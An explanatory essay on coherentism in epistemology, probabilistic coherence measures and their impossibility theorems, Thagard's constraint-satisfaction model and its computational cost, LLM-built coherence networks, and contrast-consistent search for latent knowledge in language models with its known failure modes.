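Laurence BonJour used witness cases more ambitiously in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), where he tried to solve an old problem about justification. If we justify a belief with another belief, and that one also needs a reason, the chain of reasons either goes on forever, runs in a circle, or stops at beliefs that need no support from others. Foundationalists accept the last option but have trouble finding such beliefs. BonJour rejected the picture of a chain and argued that a whole system of beliefs is justified by being coherent enough, and that a single belief is justified by being part of such a system. This theory, called coherentism, is about justification, unlike the coherence theory of truth.

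BonJour used "coherent" to mean that the beliefs are logically consistent, do not make one another improbable, are connected by many strong inferences, do not divide into unrelated groups, and leave few anomalies unexplained. He didn't specify how to weigh these criteria against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that counting inferences favours large systems merely for being large.

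Two objections to coherentism are older than BonJour's book. The isolation objection is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it is hard to see how it could reveal anything about the world outside them. A good novel, for example, can be more coherent than real life. The alternative-systems objection is that for any coherent system, there are others that are just as coherent but incompatible with it. A prosecutor could invent a file in which Smith had a motive, owned a gun and deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day, and then write the same file about each of the other nine suspects, even though at most one of the ten files can be true.

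BonJour answered both objections by giving observation a special role. Some beliefs are "cognitively spontaneous", meaning that people find themselves holding them without having inferred them from anything. Someone who looks at a table, for example, finds herself believing that there is a red book on it. Under BonJour's Observation Requirement, a justified system must include laws that attribute high reliability to a reasonable variety of such beliefs. The system must also stay coherent as new ones come in. Unlike a novelist, an investigator who believed the false file on Jones would have to reconcile it with new observations. The file would presumably run into trouble, because she would keep noticing things that didn't fit.

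This answer is sensible, but it works only if spontaneous beliefs have some connection with the facts. Olsson suspects that justification in BonJour's theory comes almost entirely from the Observation Requirement and that coherence adds little.

### Can agreement create credibility?

Lewis thought that agreement between reports can add to their credibility only if each report already has at least a little credibility of its own. BonJour replied that Lewis's own example showed "that no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required", provided that the witnesses are independent.

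We can test BonJour's claim with the ten suspects. Suppose each witness guesses at random, and so names the culprit with probability 0.1. Each is then as likely to name Smith if he is innocent as if he is guilty, so each report multiplies the odds of his guilt by one, and the probability stays at 0.1. This holds even if a hundred such witnesses all name Smith, because their agreement would be equally improbable whether or not he did it.

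This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If one report by itself leaves the probability unchanged, the witness must be equally likely to make that report whether the claim is true or false, so the report multiplies the odds by one. Because the witnesses are conditionally independent, we can multiply their factors together, and the product is still one. Michael Huemer published this argument in 1997, and Olsson extended it to witnesses who report different but related facts, such as that Robert has a gun and that he is a professional criminal.

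Real investigators would rightly be impressed by a hundred matching reports. They would conclude that the witnesses weren't guessing, which means they had given some probability to the witnesses being reliable from the start. Witnesses can also be less accurate than chance. If each names the culprit with probability 0.05, perhaps to protect him, two independent reports against Smith lower the probability of his guilt from 0.1 to about 0.02.

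William Roche reads BonJour more charitably, as meaning only that a single report leaves its content no more likely than not. The ten-suspect case then supports BonJour, since a second agreeing report raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.8. But a report that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4 already has plenty of credibility in Lewis's sense, so on this reading BonJour and Lewis don't disagree. BonJour gradually moved away from coherentism. Most philosophers who still give coherence an important role accept some version of Lewis's position, that coherence can amplify credibility but cannot create it from nothing.

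### Measuring coherence

If coherence amplifies credibility, more coherence should presumably amplify it more. Testing this requires a way to compare degrees of coherence. Lewis had only a yes-or-no definition, under which a set of statements is "congruent" if each becomes more probable when we assume the rest are true.

That definition gives the wrong result in a case that Olsson describes. In a certain town, all and only the students like to party, and all and only the people in their eighties watch birds. A few of the students are in their eighties. A murder suspect is said to be a student, to like to party, to be in his eighties and to watch birds. Each of these four claims is more probable given the other three, so the set is congruent, even though the first two claims describe a very different sort of person from the last two.

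Tomoji Shogenji proposed a numerical measure in 1999:

C(A, B) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

The measure divides the probability that A and B are both true by what that probability would be if they were independent. A value of 1 means that neither affects the probability of the other, and a higher value means that each makes the other more probable. If two witnesses both name Smith, the value is 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1), or 10. For a larger set, the denominator is the product of all the individual probabilities, so the value for three witnesses who name Smith is 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), or 100.

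Olsson and David Glass independently suggested a measure of overlap, P(A and B) / P(A or B), which runs from 0 when the statements exclude each other to 1 when they are equivalent. Branden Fitelson's 2003 measure averages how strongly the parts of a set support one another, and it also reaches its maximum of 1 when all the statements are equivalent.

These measures can rank the same sets in opposite orders. Suppose both witnesses in one pair say "Smith, Jones or Brown did it". In another pair, one says "Smith did it" and the other says "Smith or Jones did it".

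| Pair of reports | Shogenji | Olsson–Glass | Fitelson |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Smith, Jones or Brown", twice | 3.3 | 1 | 1 |
| "Smith" and "Smith or Jones" | 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The second pair is more coherent on Shogenji's measure, because its members agree on something more specific, but less coherent on the other two, because its members don't fully agree. Olsson thinks his own measure captures how far statements agree, while Shogenji's captures how striking the agreement is. That seems right, but it means "more coherent" has no single meaning even in this simple case. Philosophers have since proposed many other measures, and Hartmann and Trpin's *Why Coherence Matters* notes that they can differ fundamentally in their assessments. All of them assume probabilities that already obey the laws of probability, which is a separate requirement with its own argument from accuracy.

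### The Klein–Warfield argument

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that higher coherence can go with a lower chance of truth, however coherence is measured. In their example, a detective has good evidence that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness reports seeing him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then discovers that Dunnit has an identical twin. Her beliefs now fit together much better, but they are less likely to all be true, because she has added one that her earlier beliefs did not imply and that could be false.

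A simpler example has the same structure. Someone learns that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety cannot fly, which fit together badly, and then that Tweety is a penguin, which explains both. To put numbers on it, imagine 1,000 animals. Of the 200 birds, ten cannot fly, and eight of those ten are penguins. Of the other 800 animals, 700 cannot fly. If Tweety is one of the 1,000, picked at random, the first two claims are both true with probability 0.010 and all three with probability 0.008. Shogenji's measure meanwhile climbs from 0.07 to about 7. (The Olsson–Glass measure falls, because an extra claim can never increase the overlap. Some philosophers count this as a defect of the measure.)

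In *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (1995), Trenton Merricks objected that Klein and Warfield should have asked whether any particular belief becomes less likely to be true when it belongs to the more coherent set. In the Tweety case, the belief that Tweety is a bird becomes more likely to be true. Its probability is 10 in 710 given only that Tweety cannot fly, and rises to 1 given also that Tweety is a penguin.

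Luc Bovens and Olsson found a deeper problem in 2002. Klein and Warfield calculated the probability of the claims without counting the detective's reports of them as evidence. Suppose that three independent people supply the three claims about Tweety, and that each is ten times as likely to make her claim when it is true as when it is false. After the first two reports, the probability that both claims are true is 0.10. After the third, the probability that all three are true is 0.47. The larger set is much more likely to be true after three reports than the smaller set was after two, even though it contains an extra claim.

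So the Klein–Warfield argument fails as a general case against coherence, but it forced philosophers to state properly the claim that coherence makes truth more likely. A measure of coherence is *truth-conducive* if, whenever one set of reported statements scores higher than another, the higher-scoring set is more likely to be true given the reports, other things being equal. The reliability of the witnesses must be among the things held equal, since a coherent story from unreliable witnesses can easily be less credible than a less coherent one from reliable witnesses.

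### Two impossibility theorems

Even when witnesses are independent and partly reliable, no measure of coherence that makes the relevant distinctions is truth-conducive in this sense. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved a theorem to this effect in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*, and Olsson proved another in 2005.

*An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) shows that three assumptions about coherence contradict the claim that more coherent information deserves more confidence, other things being equal. The assumptions are that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the statements, that it applies to sets of any size, and that of any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other.

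To see why, let x be the probability that a witness makes her report if it is false, divided by the probability that she makes it if it is true. For the original witnesses to the robbery, x is 1/6. Bovens and Hartmann define reliability as r = 1 − x, so those witnesses have a reliability of about 0.83. For three statements from equally reliable, independent witnesses, the probability that all are true, given the reports, is

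a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³),

where aᵢ is the prior probability that exactly i of the statements are false. Each extra false statement requires one more witness to have made a mistake, and so brings in another factor of x. Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets with the same prior probability of being wholly true:

| | None false | One false | Two false | All false | All true, given reports, r = 0.9 | All true, given reports, r = 0.5 |
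|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Second set | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

With reliable witnesses, the main alternative to all the statements being true is that one witness made a mistake. That is more probable for the first set, so the first set is less credible. With less reliable witnesses, two mistakes at once become a serious possibility, and this is quite probable for the second set, so the order reverses. But the coherence of the statements doesn't depend on who reports them, so their coherence ranking must stay the same. A measure that ranks the first set higher therefore gives the wrong order when reliability is 0.9, and one that ranks the second set higher gives the wrong order when it is 0.5.

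A measure could escape this particular trap by scoring the two sets as equal, as Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, points out. His own theorem uses the simplest possible case, two independent witnesses who say exactly the same thing, and it doesn't treat their reliability as known. Each witness is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or guessing, in which case she makes the claim with a probability equal to its prior probability h. Here r is the probability of being a reliable witness, not the ratio-based quantity in Bovens and Hartmann's formula. Given both reports, the probability that the claim is true is

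(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h)).

The original robbery fits this model. With h = 0.1 and r = 1/3, each witness names the culprit with probability 0.4, and the formula gives 0.8 as before.

If r is 0.1, two witnesses who agree on one of ten suspects are right with probability 0.33, while two who agree on one of two suspects are right with probability 0.60. If r is 0.5, the probabilities are 0.93 and 0.90, so the order reverses again. A longer list of suspects makes each one less likely to be guilty, but it also makes two guessers less likely to pick the same name. Which effect is larger depends on how likely the witnesses were to be reliable in the first place.

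Olsson proves that the same argument works against any measure that ranks some full agreements in this scenario as more coherent than others. For any two agreements the measure ranks differently, there is some value of r at which the more coherent one is less likely to be true. A measure can be truth-conducive here only if it gives every case of full agreement the same score, and then it can't distinguish a strong agreement from a weak one.

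The Olsson–Glass measure gives every full agreement the same score, so this theorem does not rule it out. But it fails on other comparisons. Suppose two witnesses name Smith in one investigation, and in another, ninety-nine name Smith and one says "Smith or Jones". The overlap is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, but anyone would have more confidence in the hundred witnesses.

### Replies

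The theorems concern what holds in every case, so coherence can still be a good guide in most cases. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent set was more probable in most comparisons for nearly all the established measures of coherence. Roche proved that learning that a set is coherent raises the probability of each statement in it, though perhaps only slightly. Neither result gives BonJour what he wanted, but both fit ordinary practice, in which detectives treat a coherent story as a reason for confidence but remain ready to drop it.

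Bovens and Hartmann's own remedy, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), is a "quasi-ordering", which ranks some sets and leaves others unranked, including troublesome pairs like the one in the table. This is quite natural, since it is hard to say intuitively which of those two sets is more coherent, but it also means that coherence sometimes provides no guidance. Philosophers who prefer not to use probabilities can turn to Paul Thagard's model, which works with explanatory links, but Olsson doubts that switching would avoid the problem.

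Huemer (2011), in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, rejects his own 1997 argument and replaces conditional independence with a weaker condition: given that the first witness names Smith, the second is more likely to agree if Smith is guilty than if he is innocent. This still excludes copying, but it allows reports that are useless individually to combine into useful evidence. Suppose the probability that Smith is guilty starts at 0.1. If he is guilty, there is a 0.1 chance that both witnesses name him and a 0.9 chance that neither does. If he is innocent, each witness independently has a 0.1 chance of naming him. One report then leaves the probability of guilt at 0.1, but two raise it to 0.53.

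An odd side effect is that the probability of guilt in this example also rises, to 0.11, if neither witness names Smith. Huemer shows that this follows generally, and he avoids it by reinterpreting what it means for a witness to have no credibility of her own. On his new reading, her report only has to leave the probability unchanged when the other witness does not back it up.

The new conditions are consistent, but they seem to meet Lewis's requirement. If an unsupported report is equally likely whether Smith is guilty or innocent, and a supported one is more likely if he is guilty, then a report from this witness is more likely overall if he is guilty, so her word alone is some evidence against him.

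Huemer has two further objections to the impossibility theorems. He denies that coherence depends only on content, because two witnesses who both name Smith as the culprit seem to display a coherence that one witness naming him twice does not. He also wants a stricter reading of "other things being equal", which would require each statement in one set to have the same prior probability as its counterpart in the other. That rules out the comparison in the table, where the statements' prior probabilities average 0.28 in the first set and 0.42 in the second.

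But reversals can still happen on the stricter reading. In one example, two sets each contain four statements, and every statement has a prior probability of 0.35. The probabilities that 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 statements are false are 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.35 in the first set, and 0.05, 0.15, 0.10, 0.55 and 0.15 in the second. Each probability is divided equally among the combinations with that number of false statements. By Bovens and Hartmann's formula, extended to four statements, the first set is more credible when reliability is 0.9 (0.78 against 0.75) and less credible when it is 0.5 (0.21 against 0.22). Holding more things equal would eventually prevent reversals, but might leave nothing to compare. On Huemer's reading, Shogenji's measure already gives both sets the same score, because everything in its formula is fixed. Huemer still doesn't find coherentism plausible, and claims only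 that probability theory alone doesn't refute it.

Another reply is that coherence is evidence that the witnesses are reliable. In the original robbery, with r = 1/3, the first witness's report against Smith leaves the probability that she is reliable at 1/3. When the second witness independently agrees, that probability doubles to 2/3. With only two suspects, it would have risen only to 0.4, because guessers would have been more likely to agree by chance. Olsson and Stefan Schubert showed in 2007 that in simple cases like this, a higher score on Shogenji's measure means the witnesses are more likely to be reliable. However, Schubert (2012), in *Is coherence conducive to reliability?*, proved another impossibility theorem, that no coherence measure has this property in general.

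Shogenji's own explanation is less favorable to coherentism. Shogenji (2007), in *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?*, argues that a high degree of coherence indicates that the individual pieces of evidence are strong, and that their strength, rather than the coherence, supports the conclusion. The robbery calculation supports this view. It multiplied the starting odds by six for each witness, with no further factor for their agreement. Witnesses like these agree with each other 20% of the time and random guessers 10% of the time, so agreement is a sign of good witnesses. But for someone who already knows how good the witnesses are, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the reports themselves.

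Incoherence may still be a useful warning. A detective whose evidence stops fitting together has reason to suspect that some of it is wrong, even if she can't tell which part. Trpin and Justin simulated agents who treated a fall in coherence as a sign of error and filtered their evidence accordingly. The filtering tended to make the agents' beliefs more accurate when the errors were random, but it misled them when the evidence was systematically biased, presumably because the accurate reports were then the ones that didn't fit.

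## Choosing the most coherent set of beliefs: Thagard's model and its computing cost

A measure of coherence scores a given set of statements. An AI system that aimed at coherence would also have to choose the set, by deciding which statements to keep when some conflict. Some people who want to build AI around coherence expect it to save computation, because noticing that something doesn't fit should take less energy than verifying every fact. To check this, we need an exact description of the task of choosing the set.

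The philosopher Paul Thagard's 1989 article *Explanatory coherence* gave seven principles for how hypotheses fit with what they explain. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) turned the idea into a general optimisation problem.

### Accepting and rejecting

The problem starts with a list of propositions and the links between pairs of them. A positive link joins two propositions that fit together, for instance because one explains the other. A negative link joins two that contradict each other or compete to explain the same evidence. Each link has a weight, which is its strength.

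Every proposition then goes on one of two sides, accepted or rejected. A split satisfies a positive link if the two propositions it connects are on the same side, and a negative link if they are on opposite sides. A split's score is the total weight of the links it satisfies, and the most coherent split has the highest score.

Suppose the police are sure that one person committed a robbery, and suspect Smith and Jones. "Smith did it" explains why Smith's fingerprints were on the safe (weight 3) and why a witness saw a tall man leaving (weight 2). "Jones did it" also explains the tall man, but less well, because Jones is only fairly tall (weight 1). The two hypotheses have a negative link of weight 4. Four propositions allow sixteen splits, including these:

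| Accepted | Rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Smith, fingerprints, tall man | Jones | 9 |
| Jones | Smith, fingerprints, tall man | 9 |
| Jones, tall man | Smith, fingerprints | 8 |
| All four | None | 6 |
| Jones, fingerprints, tall man | Smith | 5 |

No split can score the full 10. The tall man has a positive link to both suspects, who belong on opposite sides, so at least one link must go unsatisfied.

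The result depends heavily on the weights. If all four were equal, three different splits would tie for the best score (not counting swaps of the two sides), and one of them would accept that both Smith and Jones did it. The model also considers only pairs of claims, as Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge. "Smith or Jones did it", "Smith didn't do it" and "Jones didn't do it" can't all be true, but any two of them can.

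### A theory and its denial get the same score

The second row of the table is the first with its sides swapped. In this version, Jones did it, there were no fingerprints, and nobody saw a tall man. It gets the same score because each link's contribution depends only on whether its two propositions are on the same side, and a swap doesn't change that. This is true of every network, so maximising the score can never favour a theory over its complete denial.

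Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025) call this the symmetry property in Chapter 6 of their textbook on modelling the mind. If you reversed all your beliefs, so that you now thought the moon was made of cheese and Amsterdam was not the capital of the Netherlands, your beliefs would be exactly as coherent as before. This is an especially stark case of the isolation objection to coherentism. If a network consists of several groups with no links between them, you can swap the accepted and rejected beliefs in each group independently, so every extra group at least doubles the number of equally good splits.

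Thagard repairs this by giving observations priority. Thagard and Verbeurgt distinguish two ways to do so. A *foundational* problem requires the system to accept all the observations. A *discriminating* problem only adds a bonus for accepting each one, so the system can still reject an observation that fits badly with everything else. They prefer the discriminating version. With a bonus of 2 for each observation in the robbery example, the first split scores 13 and its mirror image still scores 9.

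Now add a hospital record that Smith was in surgery at the time, with a negative link of weight 10 to "Smith did it". If the record gets a bonus of 2, the best split scores 23, rejecting the record and still accepting that Smith did it. If the bonus is 4, the best split scores 24, accepting the record and Jones's guilt and rejecting the fingerprint identification. The verdict therefore depends on how far the police trust the hospital's records, which can't be worked out from the links between the propositions.

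Thagard and Verbeurgt conclude that "truth is a matter of correspondence, not mere coherence", and they expect coherent hypotheses to match the world only because observation and experiment involve causal contact with it. BonJour's Observation Requirement serves the same purpose in his theory. A training objective built this way needs somebody to mark which statements count as observations and decide how much weight they get. If the marked statements are false, the procedure will build a coherent theory around them. Any group of propositions with no link to an observation can still switch between accepted and rejected without changing the coherence score.

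### Finding the best split

The obvious way to find the best split is to score every one. Each extra proposition doubles the number of splits, so 30 propositions have about a billion and 100 have about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer that scored a billion splits a second would take about a second for 30 propositions and some 40 trillion years for 100.

Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the most coherent split is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every case quickly would also yield quick methods for a large family of other problems. Computer scientists have looked for such methods for decades without success, and most believe that none exist. The proof uses a member of this family called MAX CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. If every link in Thagard's model is negative and has the same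 weight, finding the most coherent split is the same problem as MAX CUT.

The problem is hard because the choices interact. If three propositions all conflict with one another, at least two must end up on the same side, so at least one of the three links goes unsatisfied. The best link to leave unsatisfied depends on the rest of the network. Moving one proposition to the other side can make it worth moving another, and so on.

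NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as problems grow, and small problems are manageable. For larger ones, Thagard and Verbeurgt describe several approximate methods. One starts from a random split and keeps moving whichever proposition improves the score most, until no single move helps. (Internal coherence maximization, which trains a language model on its own labels, also uses an approximate search.) Another uses a small neural network, in which linked units switch each other on or off until they settle. The network handled historical and legal cases with more than 150 propositions in fewer than 200 rounds of updates, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best split. A third, semidefinite programming, guarantees an average score of at least 87.8% of the maximum.

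An engineer can get a high score quickly, but a high score doesn't guarantee beliefs similar to those in the best split. In the original robbery, accepting Jones and the tall man scores 8 out of a possible 9, or 89%, but it means convicting the other suspect. Blokpoel and van Rooij point out that a nearly optimal split can differ from the best one in arbitrarily many propositions. They also note that no fast method can guarantee few differences unless all these hard problems turn out to be easy.

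### Checking probabilities

Probabilistic coherence has a similar difficulty. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, gives the example of a doctor who thinks a disease requires at least two of three genes, and who finds each gene in 60% of patients. Any two of these percentages are compatible with the hypothesis, but all three together are not, because every patient would need at least two of the genes and the average is only 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 genes per patient.

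Probabilistic satisfiability is the general problem of deciding whether any probability distribution fits all the stated numbers at once. Finger explains that it is equivalent to an older test by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti called probabilities coherent if, when they are used as betting odds, nobody can design a set of bets that is certain to lose money for the person offering the odds. The doctor's probabilities fail this test, because with Finger's stakes the doctor loses at least 0.2 units whichever genes the patient has.

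With 30 yes-or-no propositions, a probability distribution has to cover about a billion possible combinations of answers. If k stated probabilities are coherent, there is always a short proof: some distribution that uses at most k + 1 of the combinations fits them all, and anyone can check it by addition. Finding those combinations is again NP-hard. *On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments* notes that this is true even when each statement is as simple as "A or B", although ordinary logical consistency is easy to check in that case.

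### What is cheap to check

Detecting a single inconsistency often takes little computation. If a witness says that Smith was in Leeds at noon and later says that Smith was in London at noon, one comparison reveals the conflict. Even in a large network of Thagard's kind, a program can quickly check whether all the links can be satisfied together. It accepts any one proposition, then follows the links to place the others on the accepted or rejected side. If no proposition has to be on both sides, the resulting split satisfies every link, so no other split is better. The problem takes much more computation when the links conflict and the system has to decide which ones to leave unsatisfied.

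So the energy argument holds for noticing conflicts between beliefs but not for resolving them. Verifying 100 propositions takes 100 checks, although some may be difficult or impossible. Finding the most coherent way to divide them into accepted and rejected is harder, because every known method that guarantees the best answer can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of propositions. A practical system would approximate, as people presumably do. That may save energy, but it gives up the guarantee that the system has found the most coherent beliefs.

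Small checks can still be informative. By the law of total probability, the probability of Smith's guilt is the average of its probability if the fingerprints are his and its probability if they are not, weighted by how likely each case is. If a language model gives 0.5 to the prints being his, 0.9 to his guilt if they are and 0.1 if they aren't, it should give 0.5 to his guilt overall. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on this law and found that their coherence varied about 4.5-fold. Persistent violations occurred on particular items and were a sign that the model's answer was wrong, which supports using incoherence as a warning.

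A check that takes little computation can also be easy to pass. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) considers a test of whether a model endorses both a conclusion and its negation. A model that endorses neither always passes, so a model that says nothing useful can rank as highly reliable.

### Language models that draw the links

People have nearly always built Thagard's networks by hand, which limits their use. Steve Huntsman and Jewell Thomas want language models to supply the links by judging whether two statements fit together. An ordinary optimisation program would then find the best split for the whole network, a step they call coherence-driven inference.

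*Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (Huntsman and Thomas, 2025) tests the first step on 76 random networks of 5 to 23 propositions, using statements written to match the links exactly. For example, "the living room is hot" conflicts with "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold". Nine models had to reconstruct each network from a single prompt. When about a fifth of the pairs of propositions had links, the three best models (o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B) had F1 scores of about 0.9. When about three-quarters had links, their scores were only 0.6 to 0.7. A revised version of the paper, *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference*, reports that small OpenAI reasoning models reconstructed sparse networks perfectly half the time.

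A computer can find the exact best split for networks this small. Even 23 propositions can be split in only about four million ways, not counting swaps of the accepted and rejected sets. But if the model got some of the links wrong, the best split for its network may not be the best for the correct one.

Huntsman and Thomas also claim "superhuman" judgement for ChatGPT 4, on thinner evidence. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, and Thagard had modelled the captain's decision with 21 propositions and 36 hand-rated links. Huntsman and Thomas had ChatGPT 4 rate the same links and preferred its ratings to Thagard's in the four largest disagreements. For instance, it rated "Track 4131 was an F-14" as consistent with "Track 4131 was taking off", which is clearly right. But they compared ChatGPT 4 with only one person and judged the disagreements themselves.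 In two of the four cases, Thagard had known that the statements were compatible and marked them otherwise for technical reasons.

Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, moved on to real disputes. In his prompt, he tells the model to ignore whether the statements are true and to give two false but consistent claims the top rating. He also asks for a rating of zero when one claim is true and the other false, which is a mistake because "Paris is in France" and "tea contains no caffeine" don't conflict. He deliberately avoids having the model judge truth because he considers language models "fundamentally ill-equipped to serve directly as arbiters of truth". In his view, they reproduce received opinion and its biases.

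Some evidence suggests that fit also affects whether models adopt claims from others. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), language-model agents needed more endorsements from their peers before they adopted a less plausible claim. An expert source reduced the number needed by enough to offset the implausibility. Giving priority to trusted sources makes sense if they deserve that trust, but an agent that reads only text may have little more than a label to judge them by.

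Users of Huntsman's own method must decide whom or what to trust. One of his examples is the televised argument between Donald Trump, J. D. Vance and Volodymyr Zelenskyy in the Oval Office in February 2025. GPT-4o extracted propositions from the transcript, o3-mini rated the links between them, and Huntsman scored all 32 ways to divide the six propositions about ending the war into two groups. The best-scoring division put three propositions about diplomacy and an early ceasefire in one group. The other group contained the statements that Russia has occupied Ukrainian territory since 2014 and has consistently broken agreements, that diplomacy has repeatedly failed because of Russian violations, and that a ceasefire without guarantees is meaningless.

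Accepting either side gave a score of 1.5. Huntsman chose the second side because he thought its statement about the occupation and the broken agreements was the only one of the six that was not speculative. He cited a history of the region's security agreements to show that this statement was true.

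## Contrast-consistent search: looking for truth by its logical consistency

Huntsman chose between two equally coherent sides by looking up the history himself. For questions that nobody can look up, it would help if the language model already contained the answer. Next-word training seems to leave traces of truth in a model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text), but the classifiers that detected these traces were trained on statements labelled true or false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels. It relies on the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

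Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is designed to recover the right answer from a model's activations even when the model's output repeats a misconception or contains an error that human raters can't detect. It leaves the model unchanged and trains only a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input. A reliable probe could then supply the labels that a training objective for truth lacks.

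### Contrast pairs and the loss

CCS starts with a list of yes-or-no questions and turns each into two texts, called a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes each text separately, and CCS records the activations at the last token.

The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth. The last word is much easier to detect but useless for finding the truth, so CCS removes its effect by normalisation. It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Suppose one activation is 11 for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 1 for the "No" version, while for "Are spiders insects?" it is 9 and 3. The averages are 10 for "Yes" and 2 for "No". Subtracting them leaves +1 and −1 for the cats, and −1 and +1 for the spiders. The activation was originally higher for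 "Yes" in both pairs, but after normalisation it is higher for the true text.

Real activations contain many such numbers. The probe computes a weighted sum of them, adds a constant and squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1, to serve as the probability that the text is true. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. If p⁺ is the probe's output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its output for the "No" text, the loss for one question is

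(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the confidence term penalises the probe unless at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0. The confidence term wouldn't work alone either, because a probe could minimise it by giving 0 to everything.

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
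|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

After training, CCS answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and an average above 0.5 counts as "yes". If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is 0.85, a fairly confident yes.

### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, common sense and reading comprehension. Its average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with the right answers. These averages leave out one model that had already trained on most of the datasets. The gain over asking directly varied a lot between models. Accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5% for T5 but fell from 64.3% to 62.1% for RoBERTa. All of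 these models are tiny and obsolete by today's standards, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

Another test put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly, whereas the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's output may have imitated the mistakes while CCS still found what the model "knew", or the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format, since a series of correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way. Most of the other models weren't misled.

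A CCS probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other tasks, slightly more than probes trained on each task separately, which is better evidence that CCS had found something general.

However, a simpler method did nearly as well. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the differences between the two normalised activations in each pair vary most. It reached 70.1% accuracy without the consistency loss. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that truth is a salient feature, meaning that it stands out strongly in the model's activations. The result also suggests that the logic in the loss contributed little to the accuracy of contrast-consistent search.

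### Any feature can pass the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features other than truth can also minimize the loss. If a feature h assigns 1 or 0 to every question, by any rule, a probe can output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is then (h − h)², which is zero, and the confidence term is also zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe therefore has a perfect loss while answering every question with the value of h.

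For example, let h be 1 if the question starts with the letter A:

| Question | Right answer | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Are spiders insects? | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is seven a prime number? | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is Leeds the capital of the UK? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

This probe gets half the answers wrong and has the same loss as one that gets them all right. A list of n questions has 2ⁿ possible sets of answers, and the loss is the same for all of them.

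Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers the values in between: for any probe and any set of answers, some other probe has the same loss and gives those answers. An easy way to see this is to swap p⁺ and p⁻ for every question whose answer you want to change. As the table of losses shows, 0.9 and 0.2 cost exactly as much as 0.2 and 0.9. (The published proof uses a different transformation, which requires a small correction to the confidence term.)

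The theorems prove that these probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. CCS can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, and both texts in a pair contain the same question. An activation that encoded only the question's first letter would therefore be identical for both and couldn't separate them. CCS would need a direction that combines the first letter with the answer, and a model may have no such direction. In practice, what CCS finds depends on which features are salient, and Farquhar and colleagues see no theoretical reason why knowledge should be the most salient.

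### Bananas, sheds and Alice

They tested this on several models, including Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the others. The accuracy of CCS and two other unsupervised methods in classifying the reviews dropped to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA mostly sorted the prompts by the added word. The results of CCS depended on its random starting values, and a substantial share of the 50 runs separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly.

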